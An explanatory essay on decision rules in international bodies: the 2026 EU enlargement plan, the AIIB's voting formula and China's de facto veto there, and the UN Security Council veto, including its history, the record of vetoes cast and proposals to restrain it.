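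Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union, Proposing Major Changes to Decision-Making* (2026) summarises a plan for a larger EU that the Commission published in October 2026. The plan proposes majority voting on sanctions, some other foreign policy matters and measures against tax fraud. Majorities could also take interim decisions in membership talks, such as opening a group of topics, but admission would still require unanimity. An "emergency brake" and the Ioannina procedure would protect members' essential interests.

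BCSDN's *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* reports that France, Germany and the Netherlands are among the countries worried about new members blocking common policies. The plan would therefore allow accession treaties to include a 15-year safeguard under which a new member could have its Council votes suspended for serious breaches of EU values. Montenegro, for example, might join with a less secure vote than Hungary's.

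The plan is not binding, and a single government can stop most of it. The treaties contain *passerelle clauses*, which allow a switch from unanimity to majority voting without a full treaty amendment, but leaders must agree unanimously to use them. The foreign policy clause excludes decisions with military implications, and any national parliament can object under the general clause. DTT-NET's *EU leaders task officials with shaping enlargement ‘proposals’* (2026) reported that the leaders asked their governments in mid-October to analyse the plan. According to The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026), the leaders' approach to reform did not change.

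### What rivals would lack

EU members accept defeat in votes partly for reasons other than the voting rule. Ministers vote on hundreds of matters a year with changing partners, so those who lose one vote expect to win another soon. The budget can also compensate losers, and Poland has received far more from it than it has paid in. But EU money can reward obstruction too. In December 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion that it had withheld from Hungary over judicial independence. The next day Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had carried out the required reforms, but many members of the European Parliament saw the money as payment for his cooperation.

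Courts matter most when a government is outvoted on something it cares about. In September 2015 the Council voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, over the opposition of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision at the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2017, but Hungary still took nobody. In 2020 the Court ruled that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken EU law, but by then the scheme had expired.

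Unlike EU members, the United States and China have no common budget, no regular votes in which to trade favours, and no shared court with authority comparable to that of the EU's. A double majority could still protect either of them from unwanted decisions, because a proposal that fails needs no enforcement. Getting one of them to carry out a decision it had voted against would be much harder, since even the EU, which has all three, could not make Hungary take in asylum seekers.

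## When a rising power writes the rules: the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013, partly out of frustration with slow reform at the IMF. The bank, which lends for projects such as railways, power grids and water systems, opened in Beijing in January 2016. Fifty-seven states signed its charter, including Britain, Germany, France and Australia, but the United States and Japan stayed out. China had accepted equal votes in a bank it founded with the other BRICS countries, and parity with Japan in Asia's currency fund. AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2026) lists China and Japan with 28.41% of the fund's votes each, counting Hong Kong's votes as China's. But at the AIIB, China took more than three times as many votes as the next member, India.

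### From shares to votes

Article 28 of the charter, reproduced in China Daily's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank Articles of Agreement* (2015), sets out three sources of members' votes. Each share, with a face value of $100,000, carries one vote. Basic votes make up 12% of the total, and each founding member also gets 600 votes.

The founders planned to take 981,514 shares. Adding 57 × 600 = 34,200 founder votes gives 1,015,714, which has to be 88% of the total. The total is therefore about 1,154,220 votes, and the remaining 12%, divided equally, gives each member 2,430 basic votes.

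| | China | Germany | Maldives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share votes | 297,804 | 44,842 | 72 |
| Basic votes | 2,430 | 2,430 | 2,430 |
| Founder votes | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Total votes | 300,834 | 47,872 | 3,102 |
| Share of capital | 30.34% | 4.57% | 0.007% |
| Voting share | 26.06% | 4.15% | 0.27% |

The formula reduced China's share of the vote by more than four percentage points, most of which went to very small shareholders. The founder votes also rewarded states for signing up early. Each founder received 600 votes, which would otherwise have required subscribing to $60 million of shares. These extra votes mattered a lot to the Maldives but hardly at all to Germany.

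### What 26% can block

Most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, so China can neither pass nor stop them alone. The most important ones need a supermajority of three-quarters of all votes and two-thirds of the governors (each member appoints one). Lichtenstein, who was the bank's first general counsel, lists them. They include:

- increasing the bank's capital, or one member's subscription
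- lowering the 75% of capital reserved for members from the region
- changing the size of the board of directors, or making it resident in Beijing
- electing, suspending or removing the president
- suspending a member
- amending the charter.

The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, pointed out that China's 26.06% was just enough to block any of these. The board of directors also needs three-quarters of the votes to approve major policies or to let the president approve loans. Admitting a new member takes only a majority of governors holding a majority of votes, so China cannot veto it.

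Taiwan is an exception, though one that does not depend on votes. The charter requires an applicant that is not responsible for its own international relations to apply through the member responsible for them. In 2016 the bank's first president, Jin Liqun, said Taiwan would have to apply through China's finance ministry. Taiwan, which has belonged to the Asian Development Bank since 1966, refused.

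Other members can also block supermajority decisions by voting together. In 2026 the European members hold about 22% of the votes, so they need only Australia or South Korea to join them. Any 36 of the 106 governors can also block a decision, whatever their share of the votes. Choosing a president therefore requires both China's agreement and fairly broad support from other members.

### A veto that did not fade

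In March 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese negotiators had offered to forgo a veto to attract European governments. China's foreign ministry replied that talk of China seeking or giving up a veto was groundless. When the founders signed the charter in June, a deputy finance minister, Shi Yaobin, said China was not deliberately seeking a veto and that its voting share was a natural result of the rules. Tempo's *China to Hold Slightly over 30 Pct of New Development Bank* reported that the ministry expected founders' stakes and votes to shrink gradually as other states joined. Jin went further when the bank opened in January 2016 and said China would gradually lose its veto this way.

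By mid-2026 the bank had approved 111 members, of which 106 had finished joining. China still had its veto, with 299,691 of 1,136,676 votes, or 26.37%, slightly more than the founders had planned. Membership had grown by half since May 2019, when China's voting share was about 26.6%, according to figures in a prospectus from AIIB (2019).

The list of shareholders in AIIB's *Condensed Financial Statements (Unaudited) for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows why. The 49 members that joined after the founders hold only about 32,400 shares between them, or 3.3% of the total, and 29 of them took 50 shares or fewer. Canada and Hong Kong hold more than half of the newcomers' shares, and Hong Kong shares a director with China. Two founders, Brazil and South Africa, took 50 shares each instead of the combined total of roughly 37,700 planned for them. All the bank's members together now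 hold fewer shares than the founders alone had expected to hold.

The formula also means that new members with little capital barely affect China's voting share. Basic votes are fixed at 12% of the total, so a new member's basic votes come out of those held by existing members, and China holds very few. One more member with 50 shares would lower China's voting share by about 0.002 percentage points.

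Only a large new shareholder could substantially reduce China's share of the vote. If Japan joined with as many shares as India, China would fall to about 24% and lose its veto. But the bank had only 23,678 unsold shares in June 2026, and even if other members bought all of them, China would still have 25.5%, enough to keep its veto. Reducing its share further would require a capital increase, which China could block. The charter also gives existing members the right to buy new shares in proportion to their holdings, and changing that right requires a unanimous vote. The charter requires a review of the bank's capital at least every five years, but the negotiators recorded that a review need not lead to an increase. This is the weakest kind of review clause, and nothing in the charter ends the veto at a set date or membership total.

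China's capital share followed from an agreed principle that shares within each region should reflect economic size, but several small changes would have removed its veto at the start.

| Change to the founding terms | China's voting share |
| --- | --- |
| Terms as agreed | 26.06% |
| China takes 17,200 fewer shares | 24.99% |
| Basic votes set at 16% instead of 12% | 24.96% |
| Basic votes set at 20%, as at the Asian Development Bank | 23.85% |

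Malaysia, Portugal and Singapore all took fewer shares than the principle allowed them. China could have done the same, and giving up about 6% of its allotment would have ended its veto. The founders could also have removed the veto by setting the supermajority at 70%, without changing anyone's votes. China could therefore have given up its veto with little sacrifice, which makes the later forecasts hard to take as a commitment, though this doesn't prove that China designed the numbers around a veto.

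### The older banks

The AIIB's threshold was a conventional choice. Lichtenstein found that other development banks also use 75% for most of their major decisions.

| | Votes needed to amend the charter | Basic votes | Leading member's voting share | De facto veto? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIIB | 75% | 12%, plus about 3% for founders | China, 26.4% | Yes |
| World Bank | 85% | 5.55% | United States, about 16% | Yes |
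| Asian Development Bank | 75% | 20% | Japan and the United States, about 12.75% each | Only together |
| Inter-American Development Bank | 75% | Under 1% | United States, 30% | Yes |

All four banks also require support from a minimum share of members, and the Inter-American bank adds conditions for members from the region. The World Bank figures are for its main lending arm.

China's veto at the AIIB resembles the one the United States has at the Inter-American bank, though China started with a smaller share of the capital than the 42% the United States held at that bank's founding. The AIIB also gives small members more voting power than the Inter-American bank or the World Bank does. But the gap between China and India, the AIIB's two largest members, was the widest between the top two members of any such bank, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). No other AIIB member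 has a weight close to China's, whereas Japan and the United States have similar weights at the Asian Development Bank.

The rules for choosing a president differ more. The World Bank's directors choose theirs by a simple majority, and the Asian Development Bank needs a majority of governors with a majority of votes, so neither bank's leading shareholder has a formal veto over the choice. By custom, however, every World Bank president has been American and every Asian Development Bank president Japanese. The AIIB's charter calls for an "open, transparent and merit-based" selection and allows two five-year terms. Jin, a former Chinese vice minister of finance, served both, and Zou Jiayi, another former vice minister, succeeded him in January 2026. China's legal power to block other candidates may have added little, since a dominant shareholder can usually get its choice anyway.

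### Why allies joined and the United States did not

The Obama administration questioned whether the bank would meet existing lenders' standards on governance and on environmental and social safeguards, and it discouraged allies from joining. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join anyway, and an American official complained to the *Financial Times* of "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France and Italy followed Britain within days, and South Korea and Australia did so before the end of the month.

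European governments couldn't stop the bank by staying away, because twenty-two Asian countries had already agreed in October 2014 to set it up. States that applied by 31 March 2015 could help write the charter and would get founder votes, while later applicants would have to accept what the founders had agreed. This is close to what Gruber called go-it-alone power, except that the Europeans had no existing benefit to lose and could have stayed out without much harm.

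They also expected to benefit from joining. Britain said that being a founder would let it influence how the bank developed, and its chancellor, George Osborne, was trying to attract Chinese investment and currency trading to London. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, spoke of helping the bank set high standards. South Korea hoped its construction firms would win contracts. Urgewald, a German campaign group critical of the bank, also says European governments joined to bring in their own standards. China could have offered to give up or reduce its veto to win these governments over, but they joined without securing that concession.

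The American position was different because the United States already led the World Bank and, with Japan, the Asian Development Bank. Joining the AIIB would have strengthened a competitor to both. The AIIB's charter reserves three-quarters of the capital for the region, so the United States would have had to share the remaining quarter with Europe and others. Congress, which was still holding up the 2010 IMF reform, would also have had to approve the money.

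Japan could have had a much larger stake as a regional member. Its government said it doubted the bank would be properly governed and feared its loans might harm other creditors. The prime minister, Shinzo Abe, said in 2017 that Japan might join if the bank resolved such questions, but Japan never joined. The absence of Japan and the United States helped preserve China's veto, since they were the two economies large enough to dilute it.

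### Canada's frozen membership

Canada joined in 2018, taking about 1% of the capital. In June 2023 the bank's Canadian head of communications, Bob Pickard, resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated the bank. Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, halted all government activity with the bank and ordered a review. The bank denied the claim, and its internal review found no evidence for it.

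The Canadian government's review was still open more than three years later, according to China Money Network's *Canada Stalls on Rejoining China-Led Bank Amid Diplomatic Tensions* (2026). Guy Saint-Jacques, a former ambassador to China, considered the bank well run and wanted Canada to ask whether Canadian companies benefited enough. Jeff Mahon, a former official in Canada's foreign ministry, suggested that China would see Canada's return as a win, so Canada should get something in exchange.

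Canada's votes have also fallen. Its 9,954 shares and basic votes should give it about 11,240, but it has 9,250. The difference is almost exactly a fifth of its share votes. Members pay for their shares in five instalments, and the bank suspends the votes on any shares with overdue payments, so Canada may have withheld one instalment.

The freeze embarrassed the bank somewhat but changed little about how it is run. Canada, with less than 1% of the votes, could not force an outside inquiry. It could have left on written notice and had the bank buy back its shares, but it did not. No other Western member followed it in suspending participation. Pickard's complaint was about staff and management, so changing the voting formula would not have addressed it.

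### Restraint or control

The argument that China has shown restraint rests mostly on the bank's lending. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that the bank had approved more than $79 billion for over 400 projects by September 2026. Loans to the Chinese government and Chinese state-owned firms made up about 6% of outstanding loans in June 2026. South Asia accounted for 38% of the bank's loan and guarantee revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 5% for East Asia. The largest borrower has been India, which has fought China over their shared border. According to AIIB (2026), more than 130 of the roughly 360 projects approved by January 2026 were joint ventures with other development banks. The Asian Development Bank, which Japan and the United States lead, took part in 67 of them.

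The bank also put its work in Russia and Belarus on hold in March 2022, although Russia is its third-largest shareholder and a close partner of China. *China's answer to World Bank faces its next test* (2026), an opinion article in the Oman Observer, concluded that Washington's warnings had proved inaccurate. Another explanation for the same record is that the bank borrows on world markets, depends on its AAA credit rating, and would have paid more to borrow if investors had seen it as a political lender. This gives China a reason for restraint whatever its intentions, but that reason would weaken if China were willing to supply more of the money itself.

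Those who believe China controls the bank look at who runs it. Urgewald's *AIIB moves closer to Beijing's center of power* (2026) argued that Zou's appointment brought the bank closer to the Chinese leadership. The directors are not resident and usually meet quarterly, while the president can approve some loans without them. Because the bank is based in Beijing, China is the member best placed to exert the kind of informal influence that Stone described at the IMF. In its accounts, the bank states that China has "a significant influence" over its policies through its votes on the board. This is an accounting category for large shareholders and does not imply misconduct, but it does show that China is not an ordinary member.

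China is not publicly known to have used its veto, but the veto could still influence decisions without being used. The chair normally judges the board's view without a formal vote, and management has little reason to propose something that China has privately rejected. China would also have no need to use its veto in the choice of president if other governments never put forward a serious rival to its candidate.

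The bank's lending fits the first reading better, while its founding terms fit the second. China has let the bank lend widely, including to a rival, but has kept the power to block changes to the bank's rules and leadership. A capital increase would test China's intentions more directly. Zou wants to double annual financing to about $20 billion by 2030, which may eventually require more capital. If other members took about 45,000 additional shares and China took none, China's voting share would fall below 25%.

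## Giving named states a veto: the UN Security Council

The UN Charter gives a veto on the Security Council by name to five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). China's veto there does not depend on its voting share, unlike its veto at the AIIB, which it would lose if its share fell to 25%. The General Assembly elects the Council's ten other members for two-year terms. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise force.

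### How Article 27 works

Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, gives each of the Security Council's fifteen members one vote.

1. Is the matter procedural? If so, any nine votes carry it and nobody has a veto. In February 2022 Russia voted against calling the General Assembly into emergency session over the invasion of Ukraine, and lost by 11 votes to 1.
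2. If the matter is substantive, did at least nine members vote yes? If not, the proposal fails.
3. Did any permanent member vote no? If so, the proposal fails even with fourteen votes in favour.

A permanent member's "no" therefore does not affect the outcome when a proposal has fewer than nine votes in favour, and the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) does not count it as a veto. News reports often use the term more loosely. Dawn described a Russian draft on the Middle East as vetoed by the United States in 2026, but it had only four votes in favour and would have failed anyway.

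The Council has treated a permanent member's abstention as consent since its first years, although the Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which seems to mean that all five must vote yes. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. In January 2020, a resolution on aid to Syria passed although France was the only permanent member to vote for it. Abstaining lets a permanent member show disapproval without being blamed for blocking a decision.

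The veto does not apply to procedural questions, but in 1945 the great powers declared that any of them could block a decision to treat a question as procedural. The Soviet Union used this "double veto" in 1948 against a proposed inquiry into the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, first vetoing its treatment as procedural and then vetoing the inquiry itself. Presidents of the Council later overruled some attempts to use the double veto, and the practice died out.

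Article 27 also requires a member that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, though not from votes on sanctions or force. According to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the independent research organisation Security Council Report, members abstained under this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951. They have hardly ever done so since 1960.

### Yalta and San Francisco

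The abstention rule is a remnant of the main argument over the veto. By 1944 Washington, Moscow and London agreed that the great powers should have a veto, but disagreed about how widely it should apply.

President Franklin Roosevelt imagined the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China keeping order after the Second World War as "four policemen". The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations and was unlikely to accept a body that could send American troops to war without American consent. But Roosevelt's officials did not want a great power to be able to stop the Council from considering disputes in which that power was involved.

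Stalin did want that. The Soviet Union expected to be outnumbered, and the League had expelled it in 1939 for attacking Finland. British officials initially opposed letting a state vote in its own case, while Winston Churchill worried about the empire and the possibility that China would use the Council to demand Hong Kong. Churchill also pressed for France to have a permanent seat, as a buffer against Germany or the Soviet Union, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*

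At Yalta in February 1945, the three leaders accepted an American compromise, the *Yalta formula*. A great power would not vote on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute, but it could veto any attempt to enforce a solution. China could therefore raise the question of Hong Kong, but Britain could veto any attempt to make it give up the territory. Stalin also secured separate UN seats for two Soviet republics, Ukraine and Byelorussia.

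Fifty states met in San Francisco that April to finish the Charter. Smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of sovereign states and that naming the permanent members would preserve the ranking of 1945 after power had shifted. They objected most to a veto over the peaceful settlement of disputes, where no great power's soldiers were at risk. Australia's proposal to remove that veto lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

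The great powers replied in a joint statement that they could not be expected to act on a decision "in which they had not concurred". They defended the wider veto by arguing that even an investigation could begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement. They conceded only that no state could veto discussion of a dispute. The Soviet Union had wanted that power, but dropped the demand after President Truman sent an envoy to Stalin.

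Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, told the objectors they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy. The relevant committee approved the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

Most of the doubters signed because the alternative was no organisation, or perhaps one that the great powers would run without them. This resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power, although small states, unlike Gruber's unwilling joiners, probably preferred the UN to no organisation at all. Small states also got an equal vote in the General Assembly and a promise that members would consider holding a conference to review the Charter, though no such conference has ever met.

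### The Council's power index

The Shapley–Shubik index shows how unequal the bargain was. An elected member is pivotal only if it joins the coalition ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members. There are 84 ways to choose those three, so its share of the power is:

**84 × 8! × 6! ÷ 15! = 4/2145, or about 0.19%**

The ten elected members together have 1.9%, and the five permanent members divide the rest equally. Each permanent member has 19.6% (421/2145), about 105 times as much as an elected member.

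The other measures of voting power are kinder to the elected members.

| | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Shubik share | 19.6% | 0.19% |
| Banzhaf share | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Power to block (Coleman) | 100% | 9.9% |
| Power to pass (Coleman) | 2.7% | 0.3% |

The Banzhaf index gives an elected member almost nine times the share of voting power that the Shapley–Shubik index does. The pattern in the last two rows holds under any index. A permanent member can always block a resolution but has little power to get one passed, because only 2.6% of the possible coalitions can pass one.

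These calculations allow only yes and no votes. In practice, permanent members often abstain on proposals they dislike, which makes resolutions easier to pass and gives elected members more influence than the index assigns them. Seven elected members can block any resolution by withholding their votes. Fewer may be enough when a permanent member also opposes the resolution, sparing it the embarrassment of a veto. In December 2014, for example, a draft resolution on Palestinian statehood received eight votes after Nigeria abstained. If it had received the required nine, the United States would have had to veto it.

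The index treats all five permanent members as equals too, although their use of the veto has differed enormously.

### The record since 1946

Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments up to the end of 2025. Two came in private votes on the choice of a Secretary-General, and the official record does not show who cast them. The table, based on *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), divides the other 318.

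| | 1946–1989 | 1990–2025 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 114 | 41 | 155 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The Soviet Union cast about 100 of its vetoes before 1966, while the United States cast none until March 1970. The United States had little need for its veto in the early Council, which had eleven members and required seven votes for a decision. It could defeat a proposal by persuading four other members not to support it. Western governments and their allies usually had a majority, so the Soviet Union had to rely on its veto.

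Decolonisation then brought dozens of new states into the UN, and the Council grew to fifteen members. The United States was now more often in the minority. It cast 67 vetoes between 1970 and 1989, while the Soviet Union cast about a dozen from 1966 to 1989. The United States has used its veto most often to protect Israel. With Britain and France, it also vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981.

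The Soviet total looks less extreme if vetoes of membership applications are excluded. Sievers and Daws, in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, count 51 Soviet vetoes against applicants such as Italy and Japan, several of which applied repeatedly. Moscow was retaliating for Western opposition to applicants from Eastern Europe. On peace and security, Russia and the Soviet Union have cast 104 vetoes and the United States 87.

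Vetoes became rare after the Cold War, blocking only ten draft resolutions in the 1990s, but they blocked 37 between 2015 and 2024, including 14 on the Syrian civil war. Britain and France have not cast one since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of its invasion of Panama.

China used to veto rarely and usually alone. From 2007 to 2025 it cast 16 vetoes, all alongside Russia, according to the list in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*. Either state could have blocked those drafts by itself, so the second veto served to share the blame and show solidarity. But China has often abstained when Russia cast a veto.

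Three more drafts fell to vetoes between January and October 2026, each with eleven votes in favour.

| Date | What the draft would have done | Vetoed by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Encouraged states to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | China and Russia |
| 17 September | Kept a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran | China and Russia |
| 30 October | Supported Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and replaced the UN mission there | Russia |

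These five vetoes bring the total to 325, on 267 drafts and amendments.

### What the veto protects

The best argument for the veto is that it has kept the great powers in the UN. Japan left the League after losing a vote it could not block, but no permanent member has left the UN. The United States kept its seat on the Council even as it withdrew from dozens of other international bodies in 2026. The veto is unlikely to be the only reason, since a permanent seat also brings prestige and a role in handling every major crisis.

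A Soviet boycott of the Council in 1950 showed what a great power risks when it cannot use its veto. The Soviet Union stayed away to protest against Taiwan's government holding China's seat. When North Korea invaded the South that June, the Council recommended that UN members help repel the attack, and no Soviet delegate was there to veto the resolution. The Soviet Union returned in August, and neither it nor Russia has tried a long boycott since.

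Defenders also argue that the veto prevents the Council from going to war with one of its strongest members. An order to use force against the Soviet Union over Hungary in 1956, or against Russia over Ukraine in 2022, could have led to a nuclear war or, more likely, gone unenforced. This argument supports a veto over military action and perhaps sanctions, but gives much less support to a veto over criticism, membership applications or a panel of experts. Australia drew roughly this distinction in 1945. The draft that Russia vetoed the day after it invaded Ukraine, for example, would have deplored the invasion without authorising force.

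This rationale also does not explain why the veto should protect permanent members' allies. The United States has repeatedly used its veto to shield Israel, and Russia has done the same for Syria, though neither ally has a permanent seat.

Russia says that the veto forces members to compromise. Sometimes it does, though largely on the vetoing state's terms. In July 2022 Russia blocked a one-year renewal of aid deliveries into Syria, and four days later the Council agreed to six months, the period Russia wanted. The sponsors of the Hormuz draft repeatedly weakened it in the hope that China and Russia would abstain, but both vetoed it (Lederer and Amiri, 2026, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*).

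The effect of a veto depends on what happens if the Council does nothing, so a veto can end something that both sides wanted to keep for a while. The American draft on Western Sahara would have extended the peacekeeping mission until April 2027, and a rival Russian draft would have extended it until October 2027. Russia vetoed the first, and the second got only three votes (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The mission's mandate expired the next day. By contrast, the sanctions on Iran stayed in force after the September veto because the vetoed draft concerned only the experts who monitored them.

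### Drafts that never reach a vote

The public count of vetoes omits proposals that governments weaken or abandon because they expect a veto. This effect is often called the *pocket veto*. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases where explicit or implied veto threats prevented meaningful action. Such cases are hard to document because a draft that nobody circulates leaves no written record. They are also hard to interpret. In 1994 several members, including the United States, were reluctant to send troops to Rwanda, so the Council might not have intervened even without the veto.

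Veto threats also matter in choosing the Secretary-General, since the Council must recommend a candidate to the General Assembly. An older count by Global Policy Forum found 43 vetoes of candidates in closed sessions, more than twice as many as France has cast in public.

The public count of vetoes can also exaggerate obstruction. Governments sometimes put forward a draft they know will fail, to make an opponent veto it publicly. A rise in vetoes may therefore mean that members disagree more, or that they have become more willing to show it.

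### The amendment lock

Under Article 108, a Charter amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, now 129 states. Two-thirds of UN members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members, so each of the five can block any change to its own veto. This requirement is stricter than Article 27, under which a permanent member can let a Council decision pass by abstaining. A permanent member can block an amendment simply by not ratifying it.

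Each permanent member can block amendments to the Charter, but all five have accepted changes that left their veto intact. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to add four elected members to the Council and raise the threshold from seven votes to nine. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified the amendment by August 1965. It reduced each permanent member's share of voting power only slightly, from 19.7% to 19.6% by the Shapley–Shubik index.

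The veto has outlasted one of the states that the Charter names. The General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's in 1991. Neither change involved amending the Charter, which still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics". Britain and France have lost their empires since 1945 but kept their vetoes. India, now the world's most populous country, can't get a veto unless all five permanent members agree.

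## Restraining a veto that cannot be removed

Each permanent member can refuse to ratify a Charter amendment, so none can lose its veto against its will. Most proposals therefore try to limit how the five use the veto, or to let other bodies act after one of them has used it. The proposals differ mainly in whose agreement they need.

| Route | Whose agreement it needs | Main proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
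| Voluntary pledge | Each permanent member, for itself | The French and Mexican declaration; a code of conduct on mass atrocities |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority or two-thirds of the Assembly | A debate after every veto; Uniting for Peace |
| Reading of existing law | The Council members who apply it | The duty to abstain; legal limits on vetoes over atrocities |
| Charter amendment | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members | Abolition; requiring two vetoes; new permanent members with vetoes |

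A useful proposal for restraining the veto must be able to pass and must bind the permanent members in the cases that prompted it. The proposals that could pass mostly leave those members free to vote as they like.

### Promises not to veto

French officials began working on a pledge to limit use of the veto in late 1999, after NATO had gone to war over Kosovo without the Security Council's approval. In 2001 a commission that Canada had set up proposed a limited version, under which permanent members would not veto military action to protect civilians if most of the Council supported it and their own vital interests were not at stake. Each member would presumably have judged for itself whether its vital interests were at stake. World leaders left any call for restraint out of their 2005 summit declaration, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States, according to Security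 Council Report.

Governments launched two pledges in 2015, during the Syrian civil war.

| | French and Mexican declaration | Code of conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it promises | The permanent members would together suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity | No state on the Council would vote against a credible draft to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes |
| States in support | 107 | 130 |
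| Permanent members in support | France | France and the United Kingdom |

The code came from the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency group, 27 states that campaign for better Council procedures. Britain would support it only if it included the word "credible", which lets each signatory decide which draft resolutions qualify. France has considered a more independent trigger, in which the Secretary-General could refer a case to the Council, for example at the request of fifty states, but the declaration does not include one.

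Russia explained its refusal in an April 2026 debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Intergovernmental negotiations on the question of equitable representation*. It argued that governments disagree about what is happening in a conflict, who caused it and what intervention would do. It cited Libya in 2011, where nobody cast a veto and, in Russia's account, the military operation that followed destroyed the state and destabilised half of Africa. China argued that the veto restrains the Council from authorising force rashly. Both arguments concern force, but Russia has also vetoed draft resolutions on aid deliveries to Syria.

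The United States has backed neither pledge. Signing would be awkward because it has vetoed several draft resolutions calling for a ceasefire in Gaza.

The pledges attracted so many signatures partly because most signatories gave up nothing by signing. France and Britain have not cast a veto since 1989, and most of the others have no veto. Russia vetoed all 18 of the Syria drafts that have been blocked by veto since 2011, and China joined it on ten. Neither has signed, so the pledges would not have prevented any of those vetoes.

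### A debate after every veto

In 2012 five small states, including Liechtenstein and Singapore, proposed a UN General Assembly resolution calling on permanent members to explain each veto in writing and not to use the veto to block action against atrocities. The sponsors withdrew the resolution after the permanent members opposed it and the UN's chief lawyer advised that it needed a two-thirds majority.

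Ten years later Liechtenstein succeeded by asking for less. The General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote on 26 April 2022. It works as follows:

1. After a veto, the Assembly's president must convene a formal debate within ten working days, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the same situation.
2. The Council may send the Assembly a special report at least 72 hours before the debate.
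3. The state that cast the veto may speak first. It does not have to explain itself, though every one did so in the debates up to the end of 2025.

The Assembly does not have to vote on anything afterwards.

Eighty-three states co-sponsored the resolution, including the permanent members the United States, France and Britain. The Taipei Times (2022) reported a week before the vote that the United States had signed up before the other two. Russia had just vetoed a draft on its invasion of Ukraine, and the resolution was a way to draw attention to that veto. Security Council Report suggests further reasons for the three members' support. France and Britain gave up little because they no longer cast vetoes, and France was also under pressure because the other 26 EU members had already co-sponsored. Most American vetoes concern Israel and the Palestinians, which the Assembly already debated often.

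The Assembly had held 13 of these debates by the end of 2025. Nine followed vetoes by Russia, two of them cast jointly with China, and four followed vetoes by the United States. In 2026 it debated the Hormuz veto. On 1 October that year it met to discuss the veto China and Russia had used ten working days earlier to block the panel on Iran.

There is little sign that the debates have changed how anyone votes. India counted 24 vetoes on 20 drafts in the four years after the resolution, or five blocked drafts a year, compared with an average of 3.7 from 2015 to 2024. Australia welcomed a fall from eight vetoes in 2024 to four in 2025, but a one-year drop is weak evidence. The totals don't prove that the resolution had no effect either, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza would probably have produced more vetoes anyway.

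Individual cases are more informative. In July 2022 the Council settled its dispute over aid to Syria nine days before the Assembly debated Russia's veto. The debate therefore cannot have produced the compromise, although Russia may have had the upcoming debate in mind. Denmark partly credited the Council's ten elected members, who had pressed together for a deal.

### Taking the question to the General Assembly

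The Assembly can also take up a question that a veto has blocked, since nobody has a veto there. It set out the procedure in its November 1950 resolution *Uniting for Peace*, after the Soviet Union had returned to the Council and begun blocking action on Korea. Any nine Council members can refer a deadlocked question to the Assembly, because the referral is procedural and so can't be vetoed. A majority of the Assembly's members can also call an emergency session. If two-thirds vote in favor, the Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including armed force after a breach of the peace.

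The Council has used the procedure eight times and the Assembly five. The Council's referral of Ukraine in February 2022 was its first in forty years. The Assembly has used it to recommend anything involving force only once, in February 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN operation in Korea. Scholars disagree about whether this request added anything to what the Council had already approved.

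The procedure was used in two crises in the autumn of 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt and the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution on its intervention in Hungary. The Assembly called for a ceasefire in Egypt and created a peacekeeping force, and British and French troops left by the end of December. The Soviet Union ignored the Assembly's demand to leave Hungary. The United States had refused to support the pound while British troops stayed in Egypt, but it had no comparable leverage over the Soviet Union.

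More recent results follow the same pattern. The Assembly has deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine and demanded a permanent ceasefire in Gaza, but its recommendations do not bind states and the wars continued. The Assembly has done better where it did not need the cooperation of the state responsible. In November 2022 it recommended a register of war damage in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, a European human rights body, set one up six months later. In 2016, outside this procedure, the Assembly created an office to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, after Russia had vetoed several draft resolutions on the war.

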